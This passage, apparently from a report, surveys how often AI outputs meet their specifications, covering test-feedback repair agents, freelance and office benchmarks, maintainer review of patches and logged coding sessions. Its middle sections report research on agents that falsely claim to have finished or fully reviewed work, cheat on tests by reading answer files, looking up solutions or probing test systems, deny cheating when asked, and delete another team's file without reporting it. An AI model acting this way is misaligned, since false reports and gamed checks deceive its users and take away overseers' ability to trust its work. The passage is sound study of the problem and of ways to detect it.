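Generating more descriptions won't solve this. Out of every 100, 20 comply. A checker that accepts all of those and 10% of the 80 faulty ones accepts 28 in total, so an accepted description has a 71% (20/28) chance of complying, however many she generates. More attempts only make it more likely that she has an accepted description to publish.

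A word counter belongs in the first row of the table, but a model judge may not. The judge in LIFT passed more than half of the responses that people had marked as failing, a worse result than the one in the last row. A judge that lenient is a poor choice for deciding what to publish, though it can still be useful for comparing models, because its errors affect all of them.

### Feedback from tests

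With code, the checker can be a test suite, and the model can use its error messages to work out what to fix. AutoChip, the automated successor to the 2023 circuit experiment, was an early example and relied on the user's testbench. Most people who report a bug don't supply tests, so the next step was to have a model write them. As with self-written circuit tests, the same misunderstanding can end up in both the test and the code.

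Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *EXECCRITIC*, reduced this risk by giving the two jobs to separate agents, both built on Qwen3.5 35B:

1. A test agent reads the bug report and the faulty code, and writes a test without seeing any attempted repair.
2. A program runs the test on the faulty code. If the test passes, it has missed the bug, and the agent has to write another. It gets five attempts.
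3. The program locks the test.
4. A repair agent changes the code. If the test fails, the agent receives the error message and can revise its work up to five times. It can't edit the test.

In one case, the software should have raised an error whenever a setting had the wrong type. The first repair skipped the check for an empty list, because the programming language treats an empty list as "false". The test caught the omission, and the next version passed.

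Tao and colleagues evaluated the system on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs in Python projects with hidden official tests. The table shows the share of bugs fixed, averaged over three runs, with repair agents from before and after training for this task:

| Tests given to the repair agent | Untrained repair agent | Trained repair agent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.2% | 68.3% |
| From the untrained test agent | 57.3% | 64.6% |
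| From the trained test agent | 64.1% | 72.6% |
| From GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.3% | 73.5% |
| Official tests for the bug | 69.4% | 77.6% |

Poor tests were worse than no tests. The untrained test agent wrote a test that failed on the faulty code and passed on the correct repair for only 22.2% of the bugs, and its feedback lowered the repair agents' scores by almost four points. After training, the test agent succeeded for 62.2% of the bugs, and GPT-5.6 Sol for 87.8%. Imperfect tests still helped, perhaps because the repair agent could submit its work even if a test kept failing.

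The rise from 68.3% to 72.6% amounts to fixing about one in seven of the remaining bugs. The system used more computation than a single attempt would, and Tao and colleagues didn't compare it with a repair agent that had the same resources but no tests. But the drop with poor tests shows that further attempts don't automatically help.

Official tests raised the score to 77.6%, so more than a fifth of the bugs remained even when the feedback was correct. A failing test doesn't show the agent how to repair the code, and a repair that passes the test can break something else. Tests for one fault also help less when a task has several requirements. On SWE-bench Pro, where the bugs are harder and typically need more tests each, GPT-5.6 Sol's own tests raised its score only from 61.6% to 62.3%. The official tests raised it to 73.4%, so most of the possible gain depended on checks that the model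 hadn't written.

### When an agent reports that it has finished

The easiest substitute for a reviewer is the agent's own summary of its work. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared 435 such reports from real programming sessions with the logs of what the agents had done. Of these reports, 162 (37%) contained at least one false or unsupported claim. A single unsupported sentence was enough for a report to count, so the 37% is not the share of tasks that failed.

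They also studied 339 claims that agents had withdrawn after users challenged them, and in 69% of these the agent had overstated its success. One agent added code to create missing database tables and reported that the tables would now exist. The user restarted the server and got the same errors. The new code was discarding every command, because each one began with a comment. Sorting out a false claim took the user 4.3 more messages on average.

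Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, gave twelve models long but feasible reviews, such as checking a set of mathematical proofs or a payment service's code. The prompts also asked the agents to explain what their review had covered. A file counted as read if the agent had seen a single line that appeared nowhere else. Even so, agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of runs. These are the results for five of the models:

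| Model | Read every file | Admitted the gap | Didn't mention the gap | Falsely claimed a full review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 13% | 1% | 39% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41% | 3% | 22% | 34% |
| GLM-5.3 | 40% | 21% | 8% | 31% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 25% | 0% | 36% |
| Grok 4.6 | 18% | 20% | 54% | 8% |
| All twelve | 32% | 13% | 19% | 36% |

Across all the models, agents read every file in 366 runs and falsely claimed to have done so in another 409. Even if the agents had claimed a full review in all 366 complete runs, only 47% of such claims would have been true. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58% of the defects that Smyth and colleagues had planted in the files, compared with 32% for agents that had read something from every file.

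These rates apply to demanding reviews and are probably too high for everyday tasks. Smyth and colleagues designed the collections of files to be large and tedious, because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour. They developed the tasks mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have made its results look worse than those of other models. They did not test the newest models, such as GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2.

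Asking the agent whether it did the work properly may not help either. The UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that most of them wouldn't admit to cheating when asked.

Checking the report against the log works better. Yang and colleagues built a detector that uses GPT-6 Astra to compare each claim with the record of the agent's actions, using a list of common kinds of false claim. Its F1 score was 93%, about 13 points higher than the same model's score when simply prompted to find unfaithful claims. Such a detector can reveal that the agent never ran the tests it mentioned, but not whether the work meets the specification, because an accurate report may describe work that doesn't comply.

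### Passing the check by cheating

An agent can also pass the check while breaking the specification. Suppose the shop owner asks an agent to make all her descriptions pass the word counter. The counter would report no errors if the agent shortened the long descriptions, but also if it raised the counter's limit from 80 words to 100.

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes the test as 25 scenarios, each with variants that the agent attempts five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one run, an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using, and didn't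 report it.

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The rates for the two Claude models and Grok come from a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). Each rate is an average over the 25 scenarios, so a model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the others would score 4%. The difference between GPT-6.2 Astra and the Claude models could therefore come from a single scenario, but Gemini 3.8 Flash's rate is too far from theirs for one scenario to explain. A user who gives Gemini 3.8 Flash unattended work should expect some of the successes it reports to be false.

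Cheating also inflates published pass rates. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks, in which a model proves success by finding a hidden piece of text. On average, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks but solved only 26.1% without cheating. Some searched the internet for published solutions, and others read the answer from the test's files. The specification may be partly at fault, because the basic prompt didn't forbid looking up the solution.

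Kouremetis added an explicit ban on cheating to the prompt, and then a stricter version that listed the forbidden methods and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. The stricter prompt reduced the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four cheated more with an anti-cheating prompt than without one. The cheating also shifted from web searches to probing the systems that ran the test. A model may break a ban like any other constraint, so a developer who needs a guarantee has to remove the access that makes cheating possible. Tao and colleagues, for example, used a separate program to run their tests and let the repair agent change only the code.

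## Paid work and everyday coding

Researchers wrote most of the tasks described so far as tests. People who pay for work, or who add a model's code to their own project, judge the result partly by unwritten standards, so output that meets every stated constraint may still disappoint them.

### 240 freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) measures how often an AI agent can complete a whole freelance project. It uses 240 finished projects, mostly from freelancers on Upwork, including animated advertisements, floor plans, audio editing and data analysis. Each project consists of a brief, the input files and the work the professional delivered. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200.

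An agent receives the brief and the files. Three evaluators compare its work with the professional's. The agent's work passes if a majority think that it satisfies the brief at least as well and that a reasonable client would accept it.

At launch in October 2025, the best of six agents, Manus, passed 2.5% of the projects. By July 2026, the leaderboard on Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* page had several higher scores:

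| Agent | Projects passed |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| Manus 1.0 | 2.5% |

Fable 5's initial score was 16.1%. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, evaluators had graded only 218 of the projects before the US government restricted access to the model. Even if Fable 5 had failed all the others, it would have scored 14.6%. Its lead over Opus 4.8 is probably real, but GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 are only five projects apart, which could easily be due to chance.

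Part of the rise since launch may come from a more generous set-up for the agents. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, report that the first agents had one hour per project and little of the relevant software. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the three newest models had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a budget of $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5, which costs more to run. A second agent also reviewed each result as a demanding client would and sent it back for revision.

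More time and software probably contributed little by themselves, since Claude Opus 4.5 had both and scored only 3.75%. The reviewing agent may have helped more. Because of that agent, the newest scores are not for first attempts, although no person gave feedback.

### Satisfying the brief and satisfying the client

Mazeika and colleagues tried grading with a rubric for each project but abandoned it because they found that work could satisfy the rubric and still fall short of professional standards, especially in design. For example, one client wanted an engagement ring redesigned with a marquise-cut stone instead of an emerald-cut one, and asked for a 3D model and realistic pictures in rose and yellow gold. Fable 5's ring was much better than earlier models' attempts, but the prongs that hold the stone had a crude, rounded shape, and the Center for AI Safety did not consider it acceptable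 as finished work. A rubric based on the client's brief would probably not have covered the shape of the prongs.

Judging work as a client would can also be more lenient than grading it with a rubric. The evaluators compare the agent's work with one freelancer's, so the agent can miss a small request and still pass if the freelancer missed it too, or if a reasonable client wouldn't mind.

Many of the failures at launch were plain breaches of the brief, however. Mazeika and colleagues sorted the faults from about 400 evaluations, and a single piece of work could have several:

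| Fault | Share of agents' work |
|---|---|
| Poor quality | 45.6% |
| Incomplete | 35.7% |
| Corrupt or unusable files | 17.6% |
| Inconsistencies, such as a house that changes between views | 14.8% |

Some videos lasted eight seconds when the client had asked for eight minutes. Other work was complete but looked amateurish. The low scores therefore reflect both failures to follow the specification and poor quality, and the published rates don't separate the two.

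The evaluators agreed with one another 94.4% of the time, but because nearly all the results were failures, they would have agreed about 95% of the time by chance. The researchers also audited every result marked as a success, which is more reassuring because a few mistaken passes could double a score of 2.5%.

Replacing the human evaluators with a model made the scores much less accurate. The Center for AI Safety built a model judge that could open files in real applications, and calibrated it so that its overall pass rate on four earlier agents matched the human one. The judge then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work, while the human evaluators passed 6.3%. For Opus 4.8, the rates were 18.8% and 8.3%. In one project, the client wanted realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom, and GPT-5.5 made an attractive one with an image generator, but its 3D model was malformed. A judge has to inspect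 the 3D model to notice this, and agents are still bad at operating that kind of software, which may partly explain the higher pass rates.

The agents' success rate did not fall as projects took professionals longer. In minutes, agents finished some coding and digital art that would take a person hours, but they couldn't do some quick jobs, such as transcribing music.

### Office documents

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tests models on tasks from professionals in 44 occupations, who had 14 years of experience on average. Tasks include preparing a price quotation for medical equipment and writing up an insurance investigation. Experts compare the model's document with a professional's and either choose the better one or call it a tie.

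APEX-Agents, a test from the company Mercor, has tasks in banking, consulting and law. It gives agents a cluttered set of files, many of them irrelevant, and a model judge grades the result against a rubric. Brand and Burnham compared all three tests in February 2026:

| Test | What counts as success | Average time for a person | Top score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | At least as good as the professional's, by human judgement | 29 hours | 4% |
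| APEX-Agents | Meets a rubric, by a model's judgement | 2 hours | 30% |
| GDPval | Preferred to the professional's or tied, by human judgement | 7 hours | 74% |

The strictness of the client's standard can't explain most of the gap between 4% and 74%, because GDPval also compares a model's work with a professional's and counts ties as successes. GPT-5.2 scored 71% on GDPval and 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index, though with different settings. The kind of work is a better explanation. GDPval mostly asks for text and office files, while the Remote Labor Index mostly asks for pictures, video, sound and 3D models, which may also be why Claude Sonnet 4 completed 39.8% of the simpler Upwork jobs in UpBench. A score of 15.8% on the Remote Labor Index is therefore a poor guide to how well a model would write a report, and a score of 74% on GDPval is a poor guide to how well it would make an animation.

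The 74% figure also does not mean that the model followed every instruction in 74% of the tasks, because an expert can prefer a document that leaves out a required table, and the professional's version could have its own faults.

Patwardhan and colleagues also found that models did better with more task context, longer reasoning and better supporting software.

Scores on office work have risen since February, though not on every test. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* page gives Claude Sonnet 5.5 75.5% on APEX-Agents and Claude Opus 5.5 73.5%. These scores are for a revised version of the test, so the rise from 30% may not all be progress. In September, Artificial Analysis reported that GPT-6 Astra did worse than the older GPT-5.6 Sol on its own adaptation of GDPval. Astra was about 45 points lower on the Elo scale, which turns a gap of *d* points into an expected share of wins:

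1 / (1 + 10<sup>−*d*/400</sup>).

A 45-point gap gives the older model an expected share of about 56%, so the difference is modest. Astra took 24 turns per task and Sol took 45, so Astra may have done less checking. But Astra beat Sol by 69% to 60% on AutomationBench, where breaking a single guardrail means a score of zero, so following explicit rules better evidently doesn't guarantee a better document.

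All three tests also make the task tidier than a real job. Brand and Burnham point out that the agent gets one fixed request and hands in one result. The agent can't ask the client what they meant, and the client can't comment on a draft.

### Patches that pass the tests

In software, a merge is the equivalent of a client's approval. A proposed change, or patch, becomes part of a shared project only when someone merges it into the official code. A maintainer, one of the people responsible for the project, usually reviews it first.

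The evaluation group METR (2026) had four maintainers from three Python projects review 296 patches that agents had written for SWE-bench Verified. Of these, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers could accept a patch or request changes, and METR didn't tell them whether a person or a model had written it.

Maintainers don't always agree with past decisions, so METR also gave them 47 human patches that the projects had already merged. They accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore divided every acceptance rate by 68%:

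adjusted rate = maintainers' acceptance rate / 0.68.

A model whose patches the maintainers accepted 34% of the time gets an adjusted rate of 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have turned down about half of the AI patches that had passed the tests. The size of the adjustment is uncertain because the baseline rate is based on 47 patches and has a margin of error of about 13 points. Within that margin, the model's adjusted rate could be anywhere from 42% to 62%.

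Some of the rejected patches didn't fix the bug or broke other code, so the tests had wrongly accepted them. Others worked, but the maintainers found them verbose or contrary to the project's conventions. The project requires patches to follow these conventions, but the bug report that an agent works from seldom includes them. Projects can put them in an instruction file, though agents don't always follow such files.

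METR does not take the result as a limit on what the agents can do. Each agent had only one attempt, while a human programmer would normally revise a patch after a maintainer's comments. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and its main improvement over Claude Opus 4 was in code quality, so later models may get more patches accepted. However, the review was lenient in one respect, because METR asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests.

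A maintainer's taste can be hard to separate from a real requirement. *SWE-Gate* (2026) avoids this problem by turning demands from past code reviews into separate tests. One set of tests checks whether a patch resolves the issue, and another checks whether it meets the reviewers' additional requirements, such as staying compatible with existing code. Many patches passed the first set but failed the second, so maintainers' objections to patches that pass the usual tests can't be only a matter of taste.

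### Merges that didn't deliver

A project can merge a patch that it should have rejected. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined patches meant to make software run faster. Projects merged 41% of the agents' patches and 80% of those written by people. But many people can merge their own work. When only merges by someone other than the author are counted, the gap disappears, with rates of 39% for agents and 35% for people. The raw merge rates are therefore poor evidence that agents' patches were worse.

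The researchers then measured 30 of the merged patches from agents. Only 18 delivered the promised speedup on their main target task, and nine brought no significant gain or made things slower. With 30 patches, the true share that delivered could be anywhere from about 40% to 80%. In 17 of 28 cases, the tests that came with the patch also passed on the old code, so running them could not show a maintainer whether the patch worked. A maintainer's approval is therefore better evidence that a patch was acceptable than that it met its specification.

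### Almost 18,000 coding sessions

Most coding agents work with a user who can comment while the agent works. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collects records of such work from public software projects. The September 2026 version of the Stanford University dataset has almost 18,000 sessions and more than 229,000 user prompts. The developers had installed a tool from the company Entire that saves each session and links it to the code they finally committed.

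The main results look contradictory at first:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Turns in which the user pushed back | 45.7% |
| Turns in which the user interrupted the agent | 4.5% |
| Agent-written code that survived into a commit | 59.4% |
| Sessions with a success rating of at least 50 out of 100 | 87.5% |

Users objected to almost half of what the agents did, yet most sessions ended fairly well. An average session has about 13 prompts, so a user might push back half a dozen times before getting an acceptable result. METR's agents had no user to correct them, which may be one reason so many of their patches failed review. Agents rarely asked for clarification before going ahead. Claude Code, the agent in about 69% of the sessions, stopped to ask in only about 3% of turns.

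The 87.5% also depends on a low threshold. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated the sessions, and its instructions allowed a rating of 50 to 69 when a significant part of the work was unfinished or had a known defect. The average rating was 73.2, in the band for sessions that met the main goal but left minor problems. Two people who rated 100 sessions were about as generous, giving 88 of them 50 or above. The figure therefore supports the claim that agents usually make real progress, but it doesn't show that 87.5% of the finished work complied with the request.

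The survival rate for code is a rough measure too, because a user may delete code that was an experiment as well as code that is wrong. Users deleted 29.8% of the agents' lines before committing, and agents or users rewrote the other lines that didn't survive. In the April version of the data, 44.3% of lines survived. That version had less than a third as many sessions and a different mix of agents, so better agents may explain only some of the increase.

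### Why pushback is not a failure rate

Baumann and colleagues count a prompt as pushback if the user corrects the agent, rejects its work or reports that something is broken. Their definition of a correction includes changing the requirements, so an agent can follow its instructions perfectly and still receive one. These examples come from the instructions for labelling the prompts:

| User's message | Label | Had the agent failed to comply? |
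|---|---|---|
| "you changed the wrong file" | Correction | Probably |
| "on second thought, skip the tests" | Correction | No, the user had a change of mind |
| "put it back the way it was" | Rejection | Perhaps, or the user disliked what they had asked for |
| "I get a 404 now" | Failure report | Probably, since a web page no longer loads |

The recorded sessions include clear cases of agents ignoring a specification and of users changing one. In one session, a user asked for a change to a README file, but the agent began running installation commands, so the user interrupted and repeated the request word for word. In another, the user asked the agent to hide a command and later wanted it removed altogether.

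Complete changes of goal probably account for only a small part of the pushback. A model that classified the users' behaviour detected a change of overall goal in 4.6% of the sessions where the agent wrote nearly all the code, and in 8.0% of the others. Smaller additions are likely to be more common. The shop owner might ask for a product page, see it, and only then realise that she wants prices in euros. Her follow-up message would count as a correction even though the page had everything she had originally asked for.

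The labels are also uncertain. A small model, Qwen3.5 9B, assigned them, and it agreed with human labels on 79 of 100 prompts when asked only whether a prompt was pushback. If it missed pushback as often as it wrongly flagged it, the overall rate is about right. If all its mistakes were of one kind, the true rate could be as low as 25% or as high as 67%.

Non-compliance can also go without pushback, because users only object to faults they notice. Security is a good example, since few people explicitly ask for it. Commits from sessions where the agent wrote at least 99% of the code introduced 0.47 suspected vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.12 when people wrote all of it. Users pushed back about equally often in both kinds of session. Differences between the people and projects may explain some of the gap, and a third of all the warnings came from a single rule about automated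 build settings. Even so, users who don't read the code are unlikely to find such faults from the program's behavior.

### Whose sessions are missing

Everyone in SWE-chat chose to install a new tool and publish their sessions. They are probably more interested in coding agents than most programmers, and perhaps more skilled at directing them. About 16% of the sessions come from Entire's own project. SWE-chat includes no private company code, and agents might do worse on such code if it is old and undocumented, or better if it is well organised.

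The most important gap in the dataset is sessions in which the developer gave up and discarded everything, because it includes only sessions that led to a commit. This inflates both the success ratings and the share of surviving code. Baumann and colleagues estimate that if 10% of all sessions had ended this way and each deserved a zero, the average rating would fall from 73.2 to 65.9. If 30% had, it would fall to 51.2.
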